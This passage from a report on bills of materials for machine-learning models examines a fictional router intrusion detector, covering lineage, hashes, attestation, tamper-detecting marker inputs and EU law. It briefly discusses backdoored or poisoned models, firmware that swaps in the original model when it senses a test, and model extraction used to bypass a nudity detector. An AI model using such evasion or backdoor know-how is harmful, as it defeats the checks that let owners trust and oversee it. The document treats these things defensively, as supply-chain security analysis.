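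A record can also pass a format check while containing values that make no sense. One example in the OWASP CycloneDX guide gives a language model a benchmark score of 58.2 with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. The score lies far outside the interval, apparently because someone mistook the 95% confidence level for the score and centered the interval on 95. For a test of about 14,000 questions, the interval should run from roughly 57.4 to 59.0.

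### Error rates need their context

The G7 list's performance cluster doesn't include precision, recall or the false-positive rate. Its examples are illustrative, so a vendor may add these figures, and both file formats can hold them. But two vendors can follow the list and still supply figures that nobody can compare, such as uptime from one and accuracy from the other.

Adding precision and recall would not be enough without the test's base rate. Suppose the router's leaflet gives 91% precision and 95% recall without any further details. With base rate b, recall r and precision p, the false-positive rate is:

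f = b × r × (1/p − 1) / (1 − b)

f is 1% if one test flow in ten was an attack, and 9% if half were. In a home with 1,000 flows a day, a detector with the same leaflet could therefore raise either ten or ninety false alarms a day.

A bill of materials should record four counts from the model's test: attacks caught, attacks missed, false alarms, and harmless inputs passed. A buyer can use them to calculate recall, the false-positive rate and the test's base rate, and then work out the precision at its own network's base rate. The four counts add up to the number of inputs tested. The record should also state what counts as one input (a packet, a flow or a time window), where the traffic came from and how the vendor separated the training and test data. A vendor could name the source network in a CycloneDX "slice", but the format doesn't require it.

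### Lineage that software can search

The G7 list's models cluster places a model's lineage in the general description, next to its abilities and limitations. One vendor might write "fine-tuned from TinyFlow" and another "based on a public traffic model". A person could investigate both, but a program searching for TinyFlow would find only the first.

The "largely derived from" relationship in the metadata cluster is a better way to record a model's lineage. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group introduces it for software derived from other software, and elsewhere calls models software components, so a vendor can reasonably use it for a model. But the list doesn't explicitly mention this use, and a vendor who fills in only the description has still followed the list. A buyer who wants searchable lineage should ask explicitly for the relationship and the parent's hash.

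The record also has to include every step in a model's derivation. If it links the router's file directly to the base model and skips the fine-tuned one, the brand can't tell whether another product shares only the base model or also the faulty fine-tuned version.

### Which file does the hash describe?

The G7 list's example for the model hash is "the hash of the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so the vendor could supply the hash of the trained 32-bit file. That hash would never match the one the brand computes from the model in the router's flash memory, even if nothing is wrong. After a few mismatches, the brand's engineers would probably stop checking.

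BSI (2024) dealt with a similar ambiguity in its guideline for ordinary software by replacing the hash of the "executable component" with the hash of the "deployable component". For a converted model, the clearest solution is to list the trained file and the deployed file as two components, each with its own hash, and connect them with a derivation link. This is consistent with CISA's general SBOM recommendation to list instances of a component separately when their metadata differ. A vendor that compiles the classifier for three chips would list one trained file and up to three deployed files.

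If the manufacturer has compiled the model into the firmware, the record should include the hash of the whole firmware image. If the linker (the tool that assembles the image) keeps the weights together, the record should also include their position and length, so that the brand can extract those bytes and hash them separately.

### Conversion, chips and changes over time

The G7 list has no element for the conversion tool's settings. The infrastructure cluster can include the runtime, but it may not cover the converter, which the router doesn't need once the file exists. Calibration data arguably belong in the datasets cluster, which covers the whole life cycle, although its examples mention only training and evaluation. A CycloneDX workflow or an SPDX build profile can hold all of this information.

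The hardware link is also a weak substitute for the name of the chip. If the manufacturer has written a hardware bill of materials, it would list the router's processor, but not whether anyone tested the model on it. The same 8-bit file can give different results on different chips, so that omission matters. Ecma International's *Overview* includes hardware lists in CycloneDX, so one file could list both the chip and the model. The draft of SPDX 3.1 adds a hardware profile, and *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) says it covers the links between physical parts, firmware and software. The draft also adds a safety profile for evidence created and checked during a system's life, which might suit test results.

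The timestamps in the G7 list record only the most recent update. The brand can reconstruct earlier changes by keeping and comparing the SBOMs of every release. That comparison reveals a new model hash but not a new threshold, because the list has no element for thresholds. A vendor could still record the threshold among the model's properties, which may include hyperparameters (settings that the developer chooses). The comparison also doesn't show which tests the vendor repeated after an update.

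The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered an element for how much an AI system decides by itself but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through safety rules. For a detector, one line in the bill of materials would be enough to record this. It would be useful because a false alarm in Korkmaz and colleagues' system disconnects the device, whereas one that appears in a phone app takes the owner only a moment to deal with.

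### A sample record for the router

The first table shows entries for the router's classifier that fit the G7 list. All names, versions and hashes are invented.

| G7 element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | HomeFlow 1.1 |
| Model producer | Chip vendor (fine-tuning); TinyFlow project (base model) |
| Model hash | SHA-256 b204…, trained file with 32-bit weights |
| Dependency relationship | Largely derived from TinyFlow, SHA-256 a91c… |
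| Model description | Labels each flow as attack or harmless. Known limits: no tests on home traffic; no slow password guessing in the training data |
| Input-output properties | Sixteen numbers for the protocol, port categories and connection flags; one score from 0 to 1 |
| Training dataset | Public testbed dataset, release 2, SHA-256 58d0…; attack times supplied the labels |
| Base model's training dataset | Unknown to the author |
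| Evaluation dataset | 10,000 flows from the same release |
| Infrastructure software | Name and version of the runtime |
| Infrastructure hardware | Link to the manufacturer's hardware list |
| Security metrics | No test with altered packets |

The second table contains the additions. A vendor could store several of them in optional fields of CycloneDX or SPDX, but they aren't separate elements in the G7 list.

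| Added field | Entry | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed file | SHA-256 7c1e…, derived from b204…; position and length in firmware 4.2 | A wrong or altered model in the router |
| Conversion tool and settings | Tool and version; 8-bit weights and intermediate values; one scale per output channel | A bad quantisation scale, or rounding that a laboratory can't reproduce |
| Calibration data | 500 random flows from the training set, SHA-256 e63b… | Decisions that change when someone repeats the conversion with other samples |
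| Alarm threshold | 0.85 in the trained model; integer 90 (0.852) in the router | A threshold that the 8-bit score can't represent, or one that changed in an update |
| Test counts, per flow | 950 attacks caught, 50 missed; 90 false alarms, 8,910 harmless flows passed; base rate 10% | Mostly false alarms where attacks are rare |
| Test network and split | Same testbed as the training data; random split | Inflated scores, and a collapse on an unfamiliar network |
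| File and hardware tested | Trained file on a PC; deployed file not tested | Extra false alarms after conversion |
| Target chip | Chip model and version of its arithmetic routines | Different decisions on another chip |
| Update history | 1.0: first release. 1.1: new calibration data, tests not repeated | An untested combination of model, threshold and firmware |
| Action after an alarm | Notifies the phone app; blocks nothing | False alarms that cut off devices without a person's approval |

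Before testing any routers, the brand could use the counts in this record to calculate a precision of 0.9% for a home where one flow in 10,000 is an attack. The random split suggests that even this estimate may be too high. The brand could also see that the 1% false-positive rate was measured by running the trained file on a PC, and that nobody has measured the rate for the file it would sell.

An engineer who has the router can read the model from flash and compare its hash with 7c1e. If they match, an independent laboratory can repeat the conversion from file b204, using the listed tool, settings and calibration data. Any difference between the rebuilt file and the router's would need an explanation.

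The record would also make the search for the password-guessing fault more precise. If the researcher traces the fault to release 2 of the public dataset, the brand looks for hash 58d0 in the records of all its products. The brand looks for a91c among the ancestors if the fault comes from TinyFlow, and for 7c1e if it arose during conversion. A product with a match still needs testing, because fine-tuning may have removed the fault. Finding no match is reassuring only if the product's record has no gaps. HomeFlow's record has one, because it doesn't identify the data behind TinyFlow.

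No single company has all the information, so several would have to contribute. Each could publish its own part and link it to the others, which CISA permits as long as the recipient can open all of them. The full record could easily be larger than the five-kilobyte model, so it makes sense to keep it at a web address for each firmware version. The router then only has to report its firmware version and the hash of its model.

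## Can such records be produced, trusted and used?

HomeFlow's record is fictional, so its entries are accurate and nearly complete. A real vendor or buyer has to get these entries from web pages, training logs or the finished firmware, and then convince others that they are accurate.

### What records of public models contain

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much information for these records a program can collect from Hugging Face. They ran a free OWASP tool on each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The tool reads a model's page and files, writes a CycloneDX record and scores the record's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.31.

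| Category | Points available | Average completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% |

The perfect result for required fields gives little information about the models, because the tool can fill in these fields itself. They hold the name and version of the record format, a serial number and the record's own version. Even the lowest results in each category (100%, 40%, 71.5%, 6% and 50%) add up to 49.1 points. The tool's 5% penalty for missing important fields reduces this to 46.6, the lowest score in the study. In practice, the scale therefore starts at about 47, and the best record reached only 68.7.

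The records listed datasets for 38,542 models (39%), licences for 71,640 (73%) and technical limitations for 16,393 (17%). Nearly all the records had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text.

None of the records contained a performance metric, an intended use or information about training. The tool probably fails to extract these details, since nearly 98,000 publishers are unlikely to have all left them out. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect the results. The results therefore depend on both what the publishers disclosed and what the tool could extract.

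A completeness score also doesn't measure whether entries are true, because the tool only checks that a field has a value. A vendor that invents a false-positive rate of 0.001% gets the same credit as one that truthfully reports 1%, and more than one that leaves the field empty because nobody measured the rate. A buyer who demanded a minimum score would encourage vendors to invent entries.

The average for Hugging Face is a poor guide to device makers. About 84% of the models generate text, and only 1,082 classify images. The study excludes private repositories and company registries, where a chip vendor would normally keep its models. The vendor's engineers may have better records than a typical publisher on Hugging Face, since they ran the training themselves, but they may be less willing to share those records.

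### Making a record from training logs

A company that logs its training runs can use the logs to help produce these records. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads settings and results from MLflow, a program for logging machine-learning experiments. The tool can also read code and documentation from GitHub and dataset details from Kaggle, a dataset-sharing site. A language model then writes the fields that need prose, such as the trained model's limitations, and the tool saves everything as an SPDX record.

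In a test on eight open-source projects, Pepe and colleagues rated 59% of 124 fields as perfect and 32% as good. The other 9%, about eleven fields or more than one per project on average, had substantial gaps or factual errors. Values copied from the logs were consistently perfect, but the language model sometimes invented details, and the files often lacked the information needed to describe limitations. HomeFlow's vendor could use such a tool to fill in the training settings and test counts, but an engineer should write the entry about slow password guessing.

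The vendor still controls the logs, and can change them before the tool reads them. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by moving training to a platform the vendor doesn't control. The vendor uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, computes hashes of the inputs and outputs, and signs a CycloneDX record. Making the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

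This approach reduces flexibility. The prototype supports only classification and regression in TensorFlow, on tables and images, and vendors can't run their own code because it could falsify the record. A small traffic classifier like HomeFlow would probably fit within these limits. But the record covers only training, so it would include the trained file b204 but not the converted file 7c1e. A similar platform could also run the conversion, with the calibration data as another hashed input.

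### Recovering a record from firmware

The retail brand may have only the router itself to work from. *Automated SBOM-Driven Vulnerability Triage for IoT Firmware* (2026) explains why it is hard to list even the ordinary software in such a device. To save space, developers remove function names, build libraries into larger programs and compress the file system.

Most tools for this job search for a known set of components. *RelicBOM* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest components from the readable text in a program, such as copyright notices and error messages. Separate fixed rules accept a suggestion only if the program contains evidence for it. On 1,173 Linux program files, the tool found 39.6% of the target components, while four existing tools found at most 0.3%. About 79% of its entries were correct.

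The older tools were bound to do badly because Yu and colleagues deliberately chose components missing from two of the tools' reference lists. But a manufacturer's private components are usually missing from such lists too. The new tool is also limited because 198 of the files don't contain the name of their own project. It identified the correct version for only 44.5% of the components it found, which matters because security warnings often apply to particular versions.

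The same approach would help less with a learned detector. Readable text in the firmware might reveal the runtime, but the model's weights are just numbers. An engineer who finds the model can record its hash, size and structure, but not its training data or test results.

### What signatures and attestations prove

Suppose the vendor gives the brand a complete record. Three kinds of cryptographic evidence can support different parts of it.

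The simplest method is to sign the model. The vendor computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key, and the brand checks the signature with the matching public key. A model often consists of several files, so the model-signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. If HomeFlow's vendor put the alarm threshold in a separate file, the signed list would also reveal a change to the threshold.

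A training attestation describes how a model was trained. The AIBoMGen platform signs a statement that links the hashes of the dataset, starting model and settings to the hash of the trained model. The brand has to trust the platform's operator, but no longer has to rely on the vendor's claim about which dataset was used. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

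The platform would also sign a model trained on poisoned data, as long as the data had a valid format. The vendor supplies the starting model, so the model's weights could already contain a backdoor that no scanner can find.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect several signed statements. Each dataset, program, configuration and set of weights gets its own signed hash, with links from the finished system back to the training data. The paper lists detecting poisoned data as one use. The hashes can reveal poisoning that happens after someone signs the dataset, but data poisoned before signing will still match its hash. The paper warns that "trusted" does not mean "secure", and it reports no experiments.

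A device attestation concerns the file in one particular router. It typically works like this:

1. The brand's server sends the router a new random number.
2. Protected start-up code has already computed a hash of the firmware, including the model.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a key that never leaves the chip.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in the record.

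The random number prevents altered firmware from replaying an old answer.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of the key signed exactly these files | How the vendor trained and tested the model, and which file is in the router |
| Training attestation | The platform made this model from these inputs, if its operator is honest | Whether the data were any good, and what happened during conversion |
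| Device attestation | A chip with this key started with this firmware | Changes in memory after start-up, and whether the model detects attacks |

All three fail if someone steals the signing key, and none of them proves that HomeFlow's false-positive rate is 1%. To support that figure, an independent laboratory could sign a statement containing the hash of file 7c1e, the hash of the test data and the four test counts. The brand would have to trust the laboratory, but it would know exactly which file the results describe.

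### What a microcontroller can afford

Hashing a small model takes little time. If a chip needs 100 clock cycles per byte and runs at 50 megahertz, it can hash a five-kilobyte model in 10 milliseconds and a megabyte of firmware in two seconds. The router could hash both each time it starts.

Other protections need more resources. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier survey of microcontrollers by Huckelberry and colleagues, who found that obfuscating the model, masking calculations against eavesdropping on the hardware, and encrypting connections with TLS were too demanding. They considered secure boot, in which the chip refuses to start unsigned firmware, and locks on reading or writing memory to be practical.

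The conclusion about TLS can't apply to every microcontroller, since Wi-Fi chips in smart-home products commonly use TLS. A chip with 512 bytes of RAM, however, has little room for any public-key cryptography. A secret key shared with the server would need much less computing power, but anyone who stole the server's copy could forge the chip's answers.

A memory lock costs almost nothing and makes tampering harder, but it also keeps the brand from checking the model's hash. If the chip can't produce an attestation either, the brand has to test the model through its ordinary inputs and outputs.

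### Checking a model with chosen inputs

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, look for inputs whose answers are likely to change if anyone alters the model. The owner secretly stores these inputs, called markers, with the correct answers, and later sends them to the device. A single different answer shows that the model has changed. If each marker has a probability p of revealing the change, and the markers work independently, the probability that s markers reveal it is:

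1 − (1 − p)ˢ

For a 99% chance of detection, the owner needs seven markers if p is 50%, and 459 if p is 1%, so the choice of markers is important. Le Merrer and Trédan tested a handwritten-digit classifier to which a backdoor had been added. Ordinary test images revealed the change about 5% of the time, while images made of random black and white pixels revealed it about 46% of the time. By the formula, ten ordinary images would miss the change more often than not, and ten random ones would catch it 99.8% of the time.

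Markers can miss very small changes. In another test, the researchers set the network's smallest weights to zero, which changed its accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, and none of their 100 markers detected the change. Markers also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the owner recorded the answers.

Conversion complicates this check because the markers most sensitive to tampering are the same borderline inputs whose answers change under harmless conversion. Le Merrer and Trédan treat quantisation as tampering. The vendor should therefore record each converted file's answers on each type of chip, or the brand will suspect tampering in routers that are working as intended.

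Even the brand's check of all 1,024 HomeFlow inputs is reliable only if the firmware runs the same model during tests as in normal use. Because the model is only five kilobytes, malicious firmware could store the original alongside a different one and run the original whenever a test seems to be under way. Device attestation makes this harder because the extra code changes the firmware's hash.

### Would the record help competitors and attackers?

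A vendor might keep the record secret because competitors could learn from it which data and base models work well, and attackers could learn what the detector misses. An attacker who read HomeFlow's entry about slow password guessing, for example, would have a good idea of what to try.

Knowing a model's lineage can also help an attacker. One study reviewed by Tsiatsikas and colleagues identified the public models from which ten phone apps had derived their own. Attacks that used this knowledge succeeded more than three times as often as blind attacks. But the researchers identified the parent models without a bill of materials, by comparing public models with those in the apps.

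Much of what vendors want to protect is already on the customer's device. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) extracted a model from SafetyCore, an Android service that detects nudity in images. Google Messages uses the service to blur such images and show a warning. The researchers could use the model to alter images so that they bypassed detection. Quantisation did not protect the model, because the researchers could reconstruct weights close enough to the originals for the attack.

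Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe similar results on a larger scale. One study extracted about 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Another reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 apps. A third converted models from apps into a form that an attacker can analyse in detail. Attacks on the converted models succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks that could use only a model's inputs and outputs.

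These results come mostly from phones, where anyone can download an app and examine its files. A microcontroller with locked memory is harder to examine. The largest study found that, even on phones, methods that read memory or measure side effects of the hardware often failed on real apps.

Model extraction reveals a model's weights and structure, which a bill of materials doesn't need to include, but not the name of a private dataset, the supplier who labelled it or the results of failed tests. The extraction studies therefore give good reason not to rely on secret weights for security, but little reason to publish everything else.

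An attacker can also buy a router and test whether it notices slow password guessing. Withholding the entry makes the attacker do some work, but it leaves customers unaware of a weakness they could have covered another way, for example by limiting login attempts.

### Sharing part of the record

A vendor can give different readers different parts of a record. For HomeFlow, the public part could contain the product name, the hash of the deployed file and a contact for security reports. Customers such as the retail brand could get the lineage, test counts and known limitations under a confidentiality agreement. The weights, calibration data and training data could go only to the independent laboratory.

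A hash can also stand in for the name of a private dataset. If two models have matching dataset hashes, the brand can tell that they share a dataset without knowing what it is. But changing a single row changes the hash, so a supplier could easily hide the connection.

Friedman and Leiserson consider a less demanding arrangement, in which suppliers keep the records and answer customers' questions. For example, a company under strict privacy laws could ask for a certificate that the training data meet certain rules, without seeing the data. Suppliers would also have to record what they don't know. Many large AI developers treat training data as a trade secret, and Friedman and Leiserson want the developers' customers to state openly in their own records that this information is missing.

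They doubt this arrangement is enough in the long run, because vague requirements and self-certification give suppliers little reason to keep good records. It is also slow in an emergency, because a brand with twenty suppliers would have to question each one and wait for the last answer before it knew which products were safe. Lineage hashes in the customer's copy of the record avoid that wait and reveal little, so they seem the most useful part to share first.

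### From a warning to a repair

HomeFlow's vendor might trace the password-guessing fault and publish an advisory with the hash of the faulty dataset or model. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, expect AI bills of materials to connect with VEX and the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a format for advisories that programs can search.

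If the brand's search finds four products, someone has to test each one. If the fine-tuned descendant in one product catches all of 60 varied, independent examples of slow password guessing, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on its miss rate for similar attacks. A VEX notice could then list that product as not affected, preferably with the test result.

The record also helps the brand choose a repair. HomeFlow 1.1 differs from 1.0 only in its calibration data. If the fault arose during the conversion of 1.1, the brand can return to 1.0. If it came from the training dataset, both versions probably have it and the vendor has to train a new model. In the meantime, the brand could lower the alarm threshold, though this would cause more false alarms.

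Some devices refuse older firmware so that attackers can't reinstall a version with known flaws, which can also make it hard for the vendor to undo a faulty update. The vendor can instead release the old model with its old threshold as version 1.2. It also needs to publish a list of withdrawn hashes, because the signature on the faulty model remains mathematically valid. Safronov and colleagues recognise this problem but leave the recall of signed components to future work.

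After the update, device attestation can show which routers still run file 7c1e. The brand can then contact those owners, or at least tell the support desk which alarms to doubt. If the hash in a router matches neither version, the brand may have a claim against its supplier. Friedman and Leiserson note that a difference between a product and its bill of materials can be an obvious breach of contract.

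### Have SBOMs made real responses faster?

No published study seems to measure whether companies with SBOMs fixed a real vulnerability sooner than similar companies without them. Friedman and Leiserson argue that component records allow a quick response, but they give no response times. They also accept that AI bills of materials don't, by themselves, significantly improve customers' supply-chain security.

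The closest measurements come from Radanliev and colleagues, who automated the records for a cancer-prediction model in a simulated secure research environment. They report that 96.2% of their system's matches between vulnerabilities and components were correct, and that manual oversight fell by 63%. The study didn't involve repairing products in the field, so these figures don't show how much sooner customers would be safe.

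The benefit depends on how much of the total response time the search takes. If a brand needs two days to find its affected products and 58 days to test and distribute an update, an instant search shortens the response by only about 3%. Many firmware images keep outdated libraries for years, which suggests finding the flaw is often not the main delay. The gain could be much larger for a fault in a shared model, because a brand without lineage records may never discover that its product is affected.

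## What does the law require of device makers?

So far, the retail brand has had to rely on its contracts for information about HomeFlow. European law already requires it to report some attacks on its routers, and from 11 December 2027 it must also keep a software bill of materials for them. Legislators wrote these rules with ordinary software in mind, and it is unclear how far they cover a machine-learning model.

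### The Cyber Resilience Act and the router

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to nearly all hardware and software with a data connection. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, which includes any company that has a product made by others and sells it under its own name. The retail brand is therefore the router's legal manufacturer. The chip vendor also has duties if it sells the chip or software kit separately.

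The European Union's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* requires manufacturers to document a product's components, partly by drawing up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. The SBOM must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", so it could list the router's web server and omit the encryption library inside it. Under CISA's minimum elements, it would have to list both. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may specify the format and contents in more detail.

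Few outsiders will see the SBOM. The brand doesn't have to publish it, but if it decides to share the SBOM with users, it must tell them where to find it. Market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, can demand the SBOM if they need it to assess compliance. They can also collect SBOMs for a whole product category to study Europe's dependence on particular software.

The brand must also exercise due diligence on components from other companies. The European Union suggests four checks: looking for a CE mark (the maker's declaration of conformity), reviewing the component's update history, searching public vulnerability databases, or running additional security tests. The first three would reveal little about HomeFlow, so the brand would have to run tests. A CE mark on the vendor's kit doesn't give the model's error rates, and a vulnerability database is unlikely to mention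 that the model misses slow password guessing.

The brand must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the router. The regulation requires at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter, although cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unofficial guide, calls five years "the default, not a floor". The regulation's introductory text lists routers among the products that often need longer support.

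Routers belong to a class of "important" products whose makers can assess their own compliance if they follow a recognised European standard. No such standard was available by 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Dedicated intrusion detection systems are in a stricter class and need an outside assessment. Adding a classifier to a router doesn't move it into that class, because only the product's core function counts. Once a standard exists, a security appliance could need an outside assessment when a router with the same five-kilobyte model does not.

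These rules require the router to protect its programs and settings against tampering, and the brand to test the router's security regularly. None of them sets a minimum precision or recall, so a router could comply even if 99% of its classifier's alarms were false.

### Reporting duties and the Commission's guidance

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents through a single EU platform. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the one on an incident is due within a month. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the duty continues after the support period, so a manufacturer may have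 to report an attack on a router it no longer updates.

The Commission published its guidance on the regulation on 27 July 2026. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but Jones Day expects authorities to consult the guidance (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The Commission may address the regulation's overlap with the AI Act in later guidance, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). For now, manufacturers have to apply general definitions to three questions about models.

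### Does the SBOM have to list the model?

The regulation defines a component as software or hardware intended for integration into a larger system, and software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code". A file of weights is part of the firmware, but it contains numbers.

The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) describes computer code as instructions, either in binary form for a processor or in a programming language. By that definition, a separate file of weights would probably be data. But some tools for microcontrollers convert a model into C++ source code, which is clearly code. The vendor's choice of conversion tool could therefore determine whether the brand had to list HomeFlow.

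Leaving the model out of the software bill of materials (SBOM) would make little sense, because the SBOM is meant to help manufacturers find vulnerabilities, and the regulation defines a vulnerability as a flaw in the product, not only in its code. This is a good argument for listing the model, but not a settled interpretation. Neither law firm's summary of the final guidance mentions machine-learning models.

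A cautious brand would list HomeFlow anyway, since adding an entry takes little effort. But the legal minimum would probably not include TinyFlow or the public dataset, because neither is a dependency, so the entry would not help much in finding other products with the same inherited fault.

### Is a retrained model a substantial modification?

A substantial modification is a change to a product already on the market that affects its compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. A router modified in this way counts as a new product and needs another conformity assessment, though the brand can reuse test results for the parts that haven't changed.

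Security updates that reduce risk and leave the purpose unchanged don't normally count as substantial modifications. Retraining HomeFlow to catch slow password guessing is meant to reduce risk, but the new version might miss attacks that the old one caught. Under the European Commission's draft, manufacturers should judge an update by its effect on risk, not by its size. The factors to consider include weaker safeguards and changes in the ability to detect an incident. By those criteria, a retrained model with lower recall could be a substantial modification, and so could a small change to the alarm threshold.

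A change in what happens after an alarm could also be a substantial modification. In one of the Commission's examples, a dashboard that only displayed alerts from machines is substantially modified when it gains the ability to restart the machines. In another, switching on automatic controls that were initially off in a monitoring system is not a substantial modification, because the manufacturer's original risk assessment covered it. A brand that might later let HomeFlow disconnect devices should therefore include this in its first risk assessment. It could also plan for retraining by stating which tests each new version has to pass.

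Moving the classifier to a cloud service might be harder to justify. Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the final guidance, a security update may count as a substantial modification if it makes unforeseen, material changes to data flows.

Only the reporting duties apply to routers sold before 11 December 2027, unless the brand substantially modifies the routers. The draft guidance said that the manufacturer would then have to comply with the regulation "in its entirety". Orrick reads the final guidance as less strict, and as not requiring the manufacturer to bring the whole product into compliance. Under the draft, the brand must also be able to show that an update was not a substantial modification. HomeFlow's update history would be poor evidence of this, since nobody repeated the tests for version 1.1.

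### Is a missed attack or a backdoor reportable?

The European Union defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. Manufacturers have to report one only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. Vulnerabilities that researchers find in good faith are exempt from mandatory reporting.

A detector with 95% recall misses one attack in twenty, but it would be hard to argue that every miss is an exploited vulnerability. If someone guesses a camera's weak password and HomeFlow fails to notice, the attacker got in because of the password. The case for reporting is stronger if the attacker knew that HomeFlow misses slow guessing and guessed slowly to avoid detection.

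A backdoor fits the definition more easily, because someone built it to be exploited. The regulation's introductory text mentions data poisoning and adversarial attacks as vulnerabilities specific to AI, although only in a passage about high-risk AI systems. Finding an unused backdoor would not by itself trigger the duty to report an exploited vulnerability. But the way it got there might count as a severe incident, a category that includes events that could impair a product's ability to protect important data or functions.

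The table applies these definitions to the router. The answers are interpretations, and no court has confirmed them.

| Event | Likely duty for the brand |
|---|---|
| HomeFlow raises a false alarm | No report |
| A researcher finds the password-guessing blind spot | Address it and tell the vendor, unless the vendor already knows; reporting to the authorities is voluntary |
| An attacker deliberately uses the blind spot | Probably report it as an exploited vulnerability |
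| A laboratory finds an unused backdoor | Address it and tell the vendor; check whether a break-in put it there |
| An intruder replaces the model in the brand's update system | Report a severe incident |
| Attackers exploit the same backdoor, but only in another brand's router | Address it; reporting to the authorities is voluntary |

The last row follows from the final guidance. As Addleshaw Goddard describes it, a manufacturer must report a flaw in a third-party component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. If twenty brands use HomeFlow and one brand's product is attacked, the other nineteen might hear of it only from the vendor or the authorities.

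Missed attacks are also hard to report on time. The deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, which cyberresilienceact.eu describes as having made an initial assessment with a reasonable degree of certainty. A missed attack triggers no alarm, so without other evidence the manufacturer may never become aware of it.

### Which detectors does the AI Act cover?

The EU's AI Act requires more information about models, but its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Providers must make these systems appropriately accurate and robust, and the instructions must include the accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The technical documentation must cover where the training data came from, how people labelled it, and any pre-trained model from another company. That would include TinyFlow and the public dataset. However, the documentation is for the authorities,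 and the Act doesn't require providers to state a test's base rate, so a buyer might still be unable to work out the precision.

Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for a high-risk product, but not its requirements for accuracy and robustness.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

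The listed uses include remote facial identification, and safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. A detector that closes a valve at a waterworks when the pressure is abnormal could therefore be high-risk. A cyberattack detector at the same waterworks probably isn't, because the Act's introductory text excludes components used only for cybersecurity from this category. The second date applies to products such as lifts and medical devices if the AI is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. HomeFlow probably wouldn't be high-risk under either route, nor would a doorbell camera that only distinguishes "person" from "no person".

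Factory machines are now regulated separately. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that the amendment removed machinery from the rules that apply directly. The Commission has until August 2028 to add safeguards for AI to the EU's machinery regulation. Ståhl and Romani describe a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The example shows why the documentation matters most for detectors that control something dangerous.

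### The United States and the United Kingdom

No US federal law requires an SBOM for an ordinary home router. CISA's minimum elements and the G7 list for AI are both voluntary. However, since 2023, makers of connected medical devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM when they apply for approval.

Federal agencies can demand more as customers. A 2020 law generally bars them from buying connected devices that don't meet federal security standards. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a government-wide rule requiring agencies to collect suppliers' statements about secure software development. Each agency now decides what evidence it needs, and its contracts can require a software bill of materials (SBOM).

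The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary security label for consumer devices, approved by the Federal Communications Commission in 2024. Under a presidential order of June 2025, agencies were to require the label on the consumer devices they buy, starting in January 2027. UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead the scheme, withdrew in December 2025, which put that date in doubt.

The United Kingdom has had binding but narrow rules for consumer devices since April 2024. Manufacturers can't use universal default passwords, and they have to publish a contact for security reports and a minimum period for updates. The rules don't require an SBOM or any information about a model.

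The UK government's AI cyber security code, published in January 2025, is much closer to what the router brand needs. Under the code, developers should document their training data and publish hashes of the model components they share, so that recipients can check the components. The code is voluntary, so HomeFlow's vendor could ignore it.

### Should disclosure be mandatory?

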